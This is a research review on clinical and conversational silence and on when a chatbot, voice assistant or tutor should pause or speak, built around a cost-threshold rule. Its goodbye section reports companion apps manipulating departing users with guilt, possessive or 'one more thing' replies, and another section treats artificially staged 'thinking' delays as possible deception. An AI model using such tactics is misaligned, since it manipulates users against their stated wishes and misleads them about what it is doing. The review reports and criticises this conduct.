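The video shows where the patients were looking, which helps distinguish two silences that would have sounded nearly the same in an audio recording. The woman with the flower shop watched her therapist, which suggests that she was waiting for something. In another session, a patient looked up as though she were thinking. Her therapist opened her mouth for a few seconds, closed it again, and waited about six more seconds before speaking.

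### Silence after bad news

Doctors and nurses who care for seriously ill people also treat silence as a skill. Back and colleagues wrote about "compassionate silence" in 2009, and *Building dignity at the bedside* describes it as communication between clinician and patient that fosters healing. *The power of consoling presence* reports that hospice nurses saw "being there", often silently, as central to consoling the dying. *Core Competencies for Serious Illness Conversations*, a review, lists knowing when to answer directly and when to stay silent among the skills these conversations require. It also repeats a rule of thumb that clinicians should speak less than half the time.

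Much of the clinical literature on silence is professional judgment. In *Integrating therapeutic silence in serious illness communication #509*, Bottussi, Rosa and colleagues describe their guidance for palliative care as expert opinion.

In *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer*, Rockwell, Woods and colleagues (2022) studied recordings of 49 conversations in which oncologists told families that a child's cancer had progressed. They looked for uninterrupted silences of at least five seconds that seemed deliberate, excluding those with an obvious practical reason, such as a doctor asking for a moment to look up results. They found 238 such silences across 35 of the conversations.

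One patient asked, "Could I die?" The oncologist said yes, and then nobody spoke for 21 seconds. In another conversation, an oncologist had just agreed that a girl deserved to go to her prom and to Disney World. A parent began to ask what would happen without treatment, then stopped mid-sentence. The oncologist waited, and six seconds later the parent asked whether the girl was going to hurt.

That unfinished question is much like the man's "And then I...". An oncologist who had answered after two seconds would probably have talked about the consequences of stopping treatment. That would have been a reasonable guess at what the parent wanted to know, but the parent's actual question was narrower and more frightening.

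Rockwell and colleagues called 103 of the silences "profound". These lasted from 5 to 102 seconds, and about three quarters came in clusters of silences less than 90 seconds apart. The oncologists often said something brief between them. One said "I'm sorry" to a crying parent and then stayed quiet for another 37 seconds. Another told a family that he or she didn't believe the disease could be cured, waited a minute, and then asked what was going through the parent's mind.

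A silence counted as profound only if it came within 60 seconds of both bad news and some sign of emotion, shared understanding or insight, so the link between profound silence and emotion partly follows from the definition. The study also involved only 17 families and six oncologists at a single cancer centre, and a recording can't show whether a parent found a silence kind or unbearable. The study does show that experienced doctors leave far longer silences than people do in ordinary conversation, and that families sometimes use them to ask hard questions.

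Palliative care researchers have tried to measure a similar kind of silence, called connectional silence, which is a pause that marks a moment of shared understanding between patient and clinician. According to *Identifying Connectional Silence in Palliative Care Consultations*, only 5.5 per cent of pauses lasting two seconds or more were of this kind. In the oncology study by Rockwell and colleagues, the 103 profound silences made up 43 per cent of those counted. The figures are compatible because the oncology study looked only at conversations about worsening disease, set a higher minimum length and excluded many ordinary pauses from the start.

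So most pauses in these consultations were not moments of connection, even though the patients were gravely ill. To find the few connectional silences, the palliative care researchers had software screen the recordings before people listened to the likely candidates. This method missed no connectional silences in the test material. Human coders working without the software needed 61 per cent more time.

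*An Acoustical and Lexical Machine-Learning Pipeline to Identify Connectional Silences* describes a later system that replaced the human listeners with three programs, two that analyse the sound and one that checks short extracts of the transcript. Together they detected 84 per cent of connectional silences and correctly excluded 92 per cent of other pauses.

Connectional silences are so rare that, even at those rates, most of the system's detections would be wrong. If 55 of every 1,000 pauses are connectional, as the earlier figure implies, the system would find about 46 of them but also flag about 76 ordinary pauses. It was worse at identifying particular types. It detected 68 per cent of emotional silences and 67 per cent of invitational ones, in which the clinician leaves room for the patient to speak.

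### Kind, length and company

There is no set length at which a silence begins to help. The palliative care researchers counted silences of two seconds or more, most psychotherapy researchers use a minimum of three seconds, and Rockwell and colleagues used five. Psychotherapy researchers regard silences under three seconds as possible stumbles in speech, and the oncology team found it hard to tell whether silences under five seconds were deliberate.

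The limit researchers chose may have affected their results. In *The Silent Treatment?*, Soma, Wampold and colleagues (2023) note that earlier research gave mixed answers about how clients react emotionally when a silence follows the therapist's words. They suspect this is partly because researchers had studied a narrow range of silences and relied heavily on what people reported afterwards.

Even so, the evidence suggests that the kind of silence is a better guide than its length to what the listener should do. Reflective silences were associated with good outcomes and disengaged ones with worse depression. In the Flemish woman's therapy, silences of almost equal length had opposite effects. Therapists also say they decide what to do by looking at the client and at what the client is working on. This conclusion is tentative because none of these studies directly compared the effects of kind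 and length.

The studies also observed silences that clients and clinicians had chosen, rather than assigning silences at random, and clinicians presumably wait longer when they expect waiting to help. In an experiment, researchers could tell therapists when to keep quiet, but the therapists would then no longer be responding to the client, which is what makes silence useful according to Levitt and Morrill.

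Other features of these studies may also each account for some of the benefit attributed to silence. The clinicians were trained, and many had known the person for months. Both sides had set aside time to talk, so a therapy patient who stopped speaking could be confident that the therapist would still be there in a minute. Most patients could also see the clinician's face. These differences are a reason to be cautious about expecting the same benefit when a machine stays silent.

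In one of the oncology conversations, a parent told the doctor through tears, "You've done everything." After 25 seconds the doctor replied, "You've done everything too," and then sat silently with the parent for another 54 seconds.

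## Does silence from a machine help people?

People often rate a chatbot slightly higher when it waits before replying, but it is less clear that the silence helps them. The study closest to emotional support changed the chatbot's words as well as its timing, and the test that best isolated delay used office tasks. A machine also lacks much of the context of a therapist's silence, such as a face and months of acquaintance.

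### Five kinds of pacing

In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang and colleagues built a text chatbot that times its replies as a good listener might. They based the timing on five kinds of pacing they identified in their ten counselling videos.

| Kind of pacing | When the listener uses it | Silence | Share of moments in the videos | Share of the chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | The speaker asks for information | None | 29% | 22% |
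| Reflective silence | The speaker describes an experience or a feeling | 1–2 s | 21% | 16% |
| Facilitative silence | The speaker is vague or trails off | 2–3 s | 31% | 34% |
| Empathic silence | The speaker voices a harsh belief or a strong emotion | 2–15 s | 16% | 26% |
| Holding space | The speaker keeps returning to something very painful | 3–16 s | 2% | 2% |

Empathic silences vary widely in length because they cover three situations. Listeners waited two or three seconds before gently questioning a belief such as "People like me just don't succeed". They waited five or six seconds before offering another perspective to someone who felt stuck, and up to 15 seconds when someone was still caught up in the emotion of a story.

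The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT‑4o model twice for each message, first to classify the message and set the length of the silence, then to write a reply to match. In the researchers' example, "I just can't stop crying today" is classified as "holding space" and gets eight seconds of silence. In that mode, the chatbot guided the user through a few slow breaths, paused, and then continued. If a user typed nothing for a minute, it sent a short message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue."

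Two researchers later read the conversations and decided which response each message called for. The classifier's choices matched theirs 86 per cent of the time. It was less reliable for people caught up in a strong emotion, matching in 11 of 15 cases.

All these silences come after the user has pressed "send", so the chatbot is delaying its own turn and can't interrupt anyone. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pauses mid-sentence, as when the man in the kitchen stops at "And then I...". It is closer to the case of the friend who hears "and then I didn't go" and says nothing for a while.

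### What improved

Fifty people took part, most of them students and all from an East Asian cultural background. Half used the paced chatbot and half used one that replied as soon as it could. Each person had two conversations of at least ten minutes, one about burnout at work and one about relationship trouble, and rated the chatbot after each.

Jiang and colleagues report effect sizes (r) between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ratings that improved. The table converts their results to percentages. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the paced chatbot gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group, counting a tie as half. Fifty per cent would mean no difference.

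| Rating | Career conversation | Relationship conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | 77% | 74% |
| Human-likeness | 71% | 67% |
| Smoothness | 67% | 71% |
| Quality of listening | 70% | No reliable difference |
| Affective trust (feeling cared for) | 68% | No reliable difference |
| Cognitive trust (confidence in its competence) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

With twelve comparisons, some results could look reliable by chance. After a strict correction for this, only the result for interactivity remains statistically significant, and the researchers measured interactivity with a single question about the chatbot's pace.

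By the same measure, someone with the paced chatbot also had a 94 per cent chance of taking more turns than someone without it. The paced group used more first-person pronouns and more emotional words in total, but their messages were hardly longer, at about 20 words against 18. The result for emotional words is weak, because the published figures match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would put the result just short of the usual threshold of significance.

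In interviews, some people described the pauses as signs of a presence. One compared them to "a faint breath in conversation". Another, who had asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone, found the slow answer more convincing than a quick one would have been. Others disliked the pauses. One forgot what they were going to say, one wondered if the system was malfunctioning, and one argued that a slow AI "didn't even put in the effort".

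Listening and affective trust improved only in the career conversation, which is odd because silence ought to matter more when the subject is more emotional. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people with career problems want practical advice as well as comfort, so they value signs of careful thought. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and didn't test it.

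### Was it the silence?

The control chatbot's prompt asked only for a supportive and reflective conversation, which left it free to answer with a list of tips. The paced chatbot's prompt was far longer and told it to acknowledge feelings, ask gentle open questions and sometimes say very little. If a user wrote that work was "just a bit tiring sometimes", its entire reply could be "A bit tiring sometimes?"

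A short question tends to get a short answer and then another question, which probably explains much of the increase in turns. More turns would also raise the total counts of emotional words and pronouns such as "I", even if people confided nothing more.

Jiang and colleagues checked for differences in content by using software to compare the meaning of the replies. Replies from different groups were about as similar as replies within the paced group, which makes a large difference in subject matter unlikely. But replies on the same subject can affect a conversation very differently, as a brief question about burnout and a long list of tips about it do.

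The on-screen messages also differed. The control showed "Thinking...", while the paced chatbot might show "Assistant is reflecting quietly" or "Assistant is in holding space". Several rating questions also mentioned pace, so people who had noticed the pauses may have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

Participants also role-played assigned problems instead of discussing their own. Each person read a short story that cast them as, for instance, a worn-out employee with unfair managers, and could click on ready-made questions if they ran out of things to say. A therapist's silence often gives a client room to approach a painful memory, but someone acting out burnout has no such memory. The longest silences were rare too, since the chatbot chose to hold space in only eight of its 426 replies.

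The study also can't show that fitting the pause to the message matters, because it had no third group whose chatbot paused just as often but at random.

### When only the delay changes

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to isolating the effect of the wait. In the study, 240 people in the United States used the same chatbot, again running GPT‑4o, which waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. People used the chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan, filling in a missing section of an article or advising a friend about a career change.

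On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after a two-second delay, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at two seconds to 6.44 at nine, while the 20-second group didn't differ reliably from either. The delay didn't change trust or the number of requests people made. The effect on thoughtfulness was small, accounting for only about 4 per cent of the variation, but it appeared even though the wait didn't depend on a message's content. Some of the paced chatbot's gains may therefore have come simply from being slower.

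Afterwards, 140 people said they had noticed a delay. Nearly half of them said it made little difference, and 31 per cent took it as the AI thinking or processing. About 14 per cent suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits, and one person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet had cut out.

What the screen shows during the wait can also change people's impression. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. One group saw a panel that displayed "thinking" for five seconds before the reply, a sentence or two about being empathetic and non-judgmental. A second group saw a panel that stressed expertise and evidence. A third group saw no panel and had no added wait. The same prompt produced the advice in all three groups.

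On a 100-point scale of emotional responsiveness, the empathetic panel scored 49, the expert panel 39 and no panel 35. Both panels lasted five seconds, so the ten-point difference between them must come from the wording. The message "Assistant is reflecting quietly" therefore quite likely contributed to the effect in the experiment on pacing. Some people called the empathetic panel fake or patronising, though, and one complained that it had led them to expect a more personal answer than they got.

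A delay can raise expectations that the reply then fails to meet. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues in which people trusted and followed an algorithm's accurate advice more when it arrived slowly. When the advice was inaccurate, the delay made them trust it less. Jiang and colleagues also cite work by Gnewuch and colleagues on chatbots, in which slower replies could strengthen the sense of talking to somebody but could also seem unresponsive, especially when people expected a quick answer. Jiang and colleagues recommend long pauses only when there is good reason to expect the reply to be worth the wait.

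These findings don't carry over easily to speech. A three-second wait with an indicator can look like deliberation on a screen, but three seconds of silence on a call are more likely to suggest a lost connection. For voice, Jiang and colleagues suggest a filler such as "Well..." followed by a short pause.

### "Mm-hm" from a machine

Backchannels are another way for a voice assistant to show that it is still there. In *Alexa as an Active Listener*, Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) had 40 people answer an Alexa speaker's questions about their goals, life choices and relationships. For one group, the speaker made small listening sounds at preset intervals. The sounds didn't depend on what the person was saying, so the software didn't have to store or analyse what people confided.

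Even so, people who heard the sounds rated the speaker as a better listener and used more positive words. Those who saw it as a good listener also tended to feel more supported. This is early evidence from 40 people, and positive words are a doubtful measure of help, since a man talking about his mother's death may need negative ones.

*A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes a study by Bavelas and colleagues in which speakers told a story better to a person who reacted to its content, as with an "Oh no", than to one who made only generic sounds. A device that makes sounds on a schedule can't react to content, and sooner or later it will say "mm-hm" at the wrong moment.

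A more capable chatbot may have less to gain from such sounds. *TANDE* (2026) tested three versions of an animated AI character in emotional conversations with young adults. One nodded, one made spoken backchannels and one stayed still. The study found no significant differences in rapport, empathy or engagement. All three versions used the same language model, instructed to acknowledge the user's feelings, and the researchers think its replies may have been supportive enough on their own. This could explain the contrast with Alexa, which had few other ways to seem attentive. The result suggests that designers should get the replies right before adding backchannels, though it doesn't prove that backchannels are useless.

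### When people go quiet for the machine

People make these sounds too, and they can learn to stop when a machine reacts to every one. In one scene filmed by Rudaz and colleagues, a visually impaired woman they call Emma uses a voice assistant for the first time. She wants ChatGPT, in its earlier voice mode, to read her the newspaper.

When ChatGPT agreed to speak French, Emma said "oui". ChatGPT had just begun its next sentence, and it broke off, said "exactement!" and started again. It also broke off when she said "d'accord", "okay", "tout à fait" and "voilà". She was using these words to encourage it to continue. After the fifth interruption she clicked her tongue and twisted her mouth, as people do after a slip of the tongue. She made no more listening sounds for the rest of the session.

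The assistant's own silences may have contributed to the interruptions. Before the last one, the assistant announced that it would read the whole text, then paused for about 0.3 seconds. Rudaz and colleagues suggest that Emma may have heard this as a request for confirmation and given it. If so, she answered a pause that probably meant nothing, and her answer interrupted the reading she had asked for.

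In the card game, the players knew such assistants better and had already adapted. When one of them asked the phone how many cards to deal, another answered by holding up three fingers and mouthing "trois". These are close readings of single scenes, so they can't establish how often people do this. But they show that a conversation may run smoothly only because the human has learned to keep quiet, a burden that ratings of an assistant could miss.

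### Accountable silence

Users often can't tell what a machine's silence means. Vafafar and colleagues hold designers responsible for making it clear, and call the result "accountable silence". They observe that designers usually treat empathy as a matter of warm wording, which leads to arguments about whether a machine's empathy can be genuine. They would rather ask whether the system takes proper care of the person using it.

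The ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy, treats caring as a practice with duties attached. Besides meaning well, a carer has to notice what the other person needs, take responsibility for responding, and watch how the person reacts. On this view, a pause counts as care only if the system can adjust when the person finds the pause unhelpful.

Vafafar and colleagues also take from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas the idea that people are obliged to respond to one another, so silence must never become abandonment. A company therefore couldn't justify an AI's silence merely because it makes an app feel calm or keeps people engaged.

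One paper proposes that the system briefly signal that its silence is intentional, let the user control the pace, and end the silence when there are signs of risk. It suggests judging the result by whether people keep control, understand what is happening and stay safe, rather than by how warm the system seems. The paper reports no experiment to test this.

The paced chatbot only partly meets these conditions. Its status bar made the silences visible, but at least one participant took its messages as an excuse for slow loading. Users couldn't shorten a pause, although Jiang and colleagues propose that future systems include a slider from "Efficient" to "Reflective".

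The most serious gap is in how the system handles risk. The classifier's instructions give "I don't know how to keep going" as an example of when to hold space, with a silence of up to 16 seconds. That sentence could be about a stressful job or about suicide, and the published prompts include no instruction to check which. The researchers warn that someone in a crisis could experience a long silence as abandonment, and they recommend a quick, simple acknowledgement when the system is unsure of its reply.

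### Is a staged pause a deception?

When a person hesitates before giving advice, others usually assume that he or she is thinking. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the server requested each reply immediately and held it until 9 or 20 seconds had passed, so people who took the added wait for deliberation were mistaken. The panel that Cox and colleagues used is more troubling because it included an explicit claim. Users read that the chatbot aimed to validate their feelings, but that statement played no part in producing the advice.

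Tan and colleagues discuss this objection and call the practice "performative deliberation", a term from Shi's classification of deceptive designs. Users can't check how long a reply really took, so they may give slow advice more weight than it deserves, and novices may do so more than experts. The participant who found slow advice about a partner's phone more convincing shows how this might happen, even if that advice was good. Jiang and colleagues add that a company could exploit the extra trust to manipulate people or collect their secrets.

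A designer might slow a chatbot down so that people reflect before they act on its advice, and defend the deception as benevolent. Tan and colleagues reply that this defence depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists. The defence is weak because the chatbot could usually tell people why it is waiting.

Another answer is to use the pause for actual computation. Jiang and colleagues point out that reasoning models need time before they reply anyway, and suggest having a model use that time to consider how the user feels. Users might still overestimate what this computation amounts to, and the pause would last as long as the model needed, which may be too short for the person.

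Tan and colleagues think that a delay caused by computation needs little justification, but that if a designer adds one to influence people, those people should be able to learn about it or control it.

The signal "Reflecting quietly" describes something the machine may not be doing. "Take your time", which Vafafar and colleagues suggest, gives the user permission to pause without claiming anything about the machine. Careful wording won't always stop users from assuming that the AI is thinking, however, because many people who saw only a pulsing cursor still inferred that it was.

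Telling people the truth about a pause would also help to show why it benefits them. The benefit should disappear if it comes only from believing that the machine is thinking about them, but remain if it comes from having time to read, think or calm down. There are a few hints that the extra time helps. One user of the paced chatbot liked being able to read line by line and start typing a response before the chatbot had finished. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, five people, all in the nine-second group, said they used the delay, for instance to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

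## When should the system hold back, and when must it speak?

An assistant should speak when the person is likely enough to want a reply. The likelihood required is higher when interrupting would do more harm, and lower when staying silent would. For example, the assistant should be surer that a man wants a reply when he is describing the day his mother died than when he is ordering a pizza. It can be less sure when answering a cry for help than when answering a remark about the weather, because ignoring a cry for help does far more harm.

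### A rule for speaking

Let q be the probability that the person wants a reply now. A wanted reply is worth 1, an intrusion costs c, and leaving a wanted reply unsaid costs d. Speaking is then worth q − (1 − q)c on average, because the reply is welcome with probability q and intrudes otherwise. Silence is worth −qd, because it costs something only if the person wanted a reply. Speaking is better when

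q > c / (1 + c + d)

If c is 3 and d is 1, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. An assistant that puts the chance at 55 per cent should therefore stay quiet, even though a reply is more likely to be welcome than not. Yang cites Horvitz for the principle that software deciding whether to act should weigh its uncertainty about the user's goals, the benefits and drawbacks of stepping in, and the user's attention.

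The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these costs.

| What has just happened | q | c | d | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person finishes a sentence | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | Wait |
| The person asks a direct question | 0.95 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | Speak |
| The person sobs | 0.30 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | Wait |
| The person may be in danger | 0.30 | 3 | 50 | 0.06 | Speak |

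Someone who asks a question has invited a reply, so a slightly early answer is less intrusive and a missing one does more harm. After a sob, even kind words can cut short what the person was starting to feel or say, so c rises. The possible emergency has the same q as the sob but calls for the opposite choice. If a man gasps "my chest" and stops, he may be catching his breath to say more, but the assistant should speak even if the chance that he needs a reply is as low as one in 17.

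Rough values of c and d are good enough for many decisions. Doubling c from 2 to 4 while d stays at 1 raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.67. Estimating q is harder, because turn detectors estimate whether someone has finished speaking, and a person who has finished may not want a reply. After "and then I didn't go", a detector could reasonably assign a 95 per cent probability that the man has finished his sentence, while the probability that he wants an answer might be 50 per cent.

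The rule so far treats silence as final, but an assistant can also wait a second and then speak. Suppose that second will show whether the person wants a reply, and that a wanted reply loses only a small part of its value, w, by arriving late. The loss from staying quiet when a reply is wanted is then w instead of 1 + d, and the threshold becomes c / (c + w). With c at 3 and w at 0.2, the assistant should speak at once only if it is at least 94 per cent sure that the person wants a reply.

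That is the best argument for waiting, but it weakens as the silence continues. Many speakers resume within a second or two, so the early part of a silence is informative, but after 15 seconds another second of silence adds little information. Meanwhile q rises, because the person is more likely to have finished, and d rises, because they may start to wonder whether the connection has dropped. Suppose that one second after "And then I..." q is 0.1 and d is 0.5. The threshold is 0.67, so the assistant should wait. If q has reached 0.6 and d has reached 2 after 20 seconds, the threshold is 0.5, and the assistant should say something, though it need not say much.

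### Pauses, grief and other people's talk

A pause to think is usually an easy case. The person wants to keep talking, so q is close to zero, and a reply can only get in the way. A pause to find a word is less clear. A man who says "the form, the, what do you call it" would probably like the assistant to supply "probate". But a language learner who hesitates in the same way is there to practise finding the word, and OpenAI instructs its sample Hindi tutor not to fill a hesitation or finish the learner's phrase.

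Grief raises c more than it lowers q. When the man in the kitchen says "and then I didn't go", he may want comfort, a question or nothing at all. The clinical research suggests that the kind of silence matters more than its length, and a system can seldom identify the kind reliably. So it should wait at first, and when it speaks, it should say something that leaves him free to continue or stop.

When the man speaks to his sister, q is close to zero again, and intruding may do more harm than usual because a reply could reveal to her what he had just been confiding. Missing a request does little harm, since he can repeat it and address the assistant directly.

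"Just listen" is a direct instruction about q. Until the person withdraws it, the assistant should assume that they don't want a reply, even after a finished sentence and a long silence. OpenAI's prompting guide includes a coach who listens to someone talk about a hard workout. The coach holds back questions, corrections and advice until the speaker explicitly invites them, then gives one brief sentence and stops. It also makes roughly eight to twelve encouraging sounds in half a minute, which might suit an athlete but would be far too many for a man describing his mother's death.

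The request to listen ends when the person asks for something else. If the man talks for five minutes and then asks, "Was I wrong not to go?", he has probably released the assistant from its promise to just listen. An assistant that stays silent or murmurs "mm-hm" is no longer doing what he asked.

### A learner working on a problem

A learner may want an answer that would leave them worse off. A student stuck on a fraction problem would often be glad to have the solution, but if she came to learn fractions, she may regret taking it when the exam comes. For a tutor, q should therefore be the chance that the reply serves the purpose the learner came with.

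Research on human teachers supports some patience. *Wait Time* (Rowe, 1986) summarised nearly 20 years of work on two classroom silences, one after the teacher asks a question and one after a student stops speaking. Teachers typically let each last a second or less. Rowe noticed three lessons in each of two sets of recordings, one from high schools and one from elementary schools, where the pauses averaged more than three seconds and students participated more fully. She and a group of teachers then lengthened the two silences separately and together to see what changed.

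When the pauses averaged about three seconds, students' answers were 300 to 700 per cent longer. Students also backed up more of their conclusions with evidence, asked more questions and responded more to each other. At the usual pace, as many as 30 per cent of questions got no answer or an "I don't know". The effects appeared when pauses exceeded about 2.7 seconds, and smaller increases made little difference.

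Rowe considered the pause after the student's answer the more important one. Students' explanations contained long pauses of their own, and teachers who reacted quickly seemed to cut them off. A voice tutor that replies after 800 milliseconds of silence would also cut students off.

Longer pauses also seemed to give students more confidence. In one series of studies, Rowe let individual students work with laboratory apparatus and said "I disagree" whenever they stated a relationship they had found. Among students from an experimental science programme, three quarters of those whose teachers waited about three seconds defended their findings through three disagreements, compared with fewer than half of those whose teachers made the usual short pauses. The classes may have differed in other ways, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference.

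Tobin (1987), in *The Role of Wait Time in Higher Cognitive Level Learning*, later reviewed studies across subjects and ages and found that students did better on demanding science material when these pauses averaged more than three seconds. Some studies also found gains in middle-school mathematics. Tobin attributed the benefit to the extra time to think.

Ingram and Elliott offer another explanation in *A critical analysis of the role of wait time in classroom interactions*. A student who answers and gets no response may think something is wrong with the answer, and so add to it or change it. In one of their mathematics lessons, a student says "ninety nine" and the teacher doesn't respond. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the student asks whether he should add the numbers together, and 2.5 seconds later, with the teacher still silent, he changes his answer to a hundred and fifty.

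The silence helped that student, but it might have led a student with the right answer to abandon it. Ingram and Elliott warn that pauses can make students less confident, and they oppose telling teachers to leave at least three seconds every time. They cite a study by Duell in which university students did worse on demanding material when the wait grew from three seconds to more than six, though the study didn't use natural classroom talk and covered only the pause after a question. In other research, the wait bored some students who could answer quickly.

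Waiting is easier for a tutor that works with one student, because no classmate will answer while she thinks. The tutor can also say why it is quiet. "Tell me how you got that" invites an explanation without the worry that silence alone can cause, and the tutor can then wait as long as the student needs.

Teachers can also end a student's thinking by echoing the answer. Rowe describes a class in which the teacher had stopped repeating what students said. When one student asked why, another explained that when the teacher repeated answers, her tone showed which ones she liked, "and we can stop thinking". A voice tutor that greets right answers with a bright "got it!" and wrong ones with a flat "okay" would give the same clues.

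Recent trials of AI tutors mostly concern a different kind of restraint, in which the tutor replies promptly but withholds the solution. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT‑4 chatbot did 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI than students who never had access to the chatbot. A version with teaching safeguards essentially eliminated the harm. According to Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, students with the ordinary chatbot probably asked for answers and copied them, while the other version gave step-by-step hints.

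*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the safeguards reduced a loss but produced no gain over having no AI. It contrasts this with a trial by Kestin and colleagues, in which undergraduates learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. That tutor also had structured content and teaching guidance, so its success can't be credited to hints alone.

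Other experiments disagree about whether AI help harms learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the result in its title from an experiment that gave one group 11 fraction problems with GPT‑5 in a sidebar, then three more without it. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI scored higher on tests and were still ahead by about a fifth of a standard deviation a week later. A tutor therefore has no general reason to treat every answer as harmful.

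Adding an AI tutor to a course doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. The trial compared having the tutor with not having it, so it can't show whether a tutor that held back more would have done better.

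AI tutors don't always follow an instruction to withhold the answer. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined the last message in each of 379 conversations between cybersecurity students and an AI tutor instructed to guide students through questions. The tutor gave away the solution in 14.5 per cent of these messages. In most of the others, it told the student what to try next or broke the problem into steps.

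*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which a mathematics platform opened a tutoring chat only after a student had tried the first question of a unit and got it wrong. The tutor was sometimes a human and sometimes Google's LearnLM under human supervision. A student who didn't want to talk could cancel the chat and immediately get a short written hint instead.

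Students can also ask for restraint themselves. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes an experiment at a university in Chile, where some students received three emails before their final exam. The emails suggested prompts asking the AI to act as an econometrics tutor, guide them step by step and not give final answers immediately. Those students did better in the exam. They could stop using the prompts at any time, so the restraint was voluntary.

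A tutor should hold back the solution while the learner is making progress, explain that it is doing so, and give the answer if the learner still wants it after a real attempt. But someone who asks how to fill in a tax form usually isn't trying to learn tax law, so an assistant that answers with a guiding question is withholding a reply the person wants and should get.

### When the user says goodbye

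A person who says goodbye wants only a short farewell. Many companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, try to keep the person talking instead. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of these apps and collected 200 replies from each. GPT‑4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply tried to manipulate the user into staying.

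Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, had none. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer, and some demanded an answer. Others hinted at something worth staying for, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. Because each test was a new conversation with a simulated user, the figures don't show how the apps treat people who have used them for months.

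The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" on average sent 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who received "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" on average sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

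Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while people who received the more possessive replies often wrote back in anger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Over 40 per cent answered politely (one told the companion, "You take care of yourself too"), as they might have done with a person.

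A company that counted these extra messages as a success would be using the wrong value of c. If intrusions do the company no harm, the threshold falls to zero, and the assistant should always say one more thing. Market pressure won't reliably correct this. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people the same replies and asked how they would react, the possessive ones made people more inclined to leave the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, had no such effect, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

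OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT‑Live suggests telling the model to stop at once, without finishing its sentence or adding an acknowledgment, if the user asks to end the conversation while it is speaking. If the model isn't speaking when the user says goodbye, a brief "bye, take care" is better, because people normally expect a goodbye in return.

Yang's planner for text chat raises the same problem over a longer timescale. Yang gives the example of a conversation in which both sides have said goodbye, after which the system might need to start a new one unprompted. An optional limit on silence, which the user has to enable and can switch off, eventually forces it to. A message two days later can be a welcome check-in if the user has consented by enabling the limit, but otherwise it would be another attempt to reopen a conversation the user had ended.

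Some goodbyes need an answer. If the man in the kitchen says "goodbye, and thank you for everything" after an hour of talking about how little he has left, the assistant should ask whether he is safe. Assistants should therefore look closely at what a goodbye means, but this doesn't justify an app that tries to keep every user from leaving.

### When silence is wrong

**A direct question** should get a direct answer, even in an emotional conversation. A short pause first may be fine, but the assistant shouldn't offer silence or sympathy instead of an answer. If it doesn't know, it should say so. The exception is a question that isn't a request for an answer. Someone who says "Why didn't I just go?" may be asking himself, so the assistant can wait to see whether he goes on.

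**A dangerous mistake** can justify an interruption. Suppose someone thinking aloud says, "I've had four of these tablets, so I'll take another four now and four at ten." They are still talking and may not want a reply yet, but they would if they knew the risk. Here, q should mean the chance that the person would welcome the reply if they knew what the assistant knows. With d at 30 and c at 3, the threshold falls to 0.09. OpenAI suggests letting a model interrupt only when doing so materially improves the exchange, for example by preventing a major misunderstanding.

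Most mistakes don't require the system to speak. A man who says his mother died on the fifth and then says it was the sixth doesn't need to be corrected, and a student who adds two fractions incorrectly may find the error herself.

**Signs of self-harm** call for a low threshold for speaking, which produces many false alarms. If an assistant speaks whenever there is at least a one in 18 chance that someone is at risk, it will be wrong in 17 of every 18 borderline cases. Its first response should therefore do little harm if it has misunderstood. It could ask, "Are you safe right now?" A recorded warning followed by a list of telephone numbers could make a grieving man regret having spoken.

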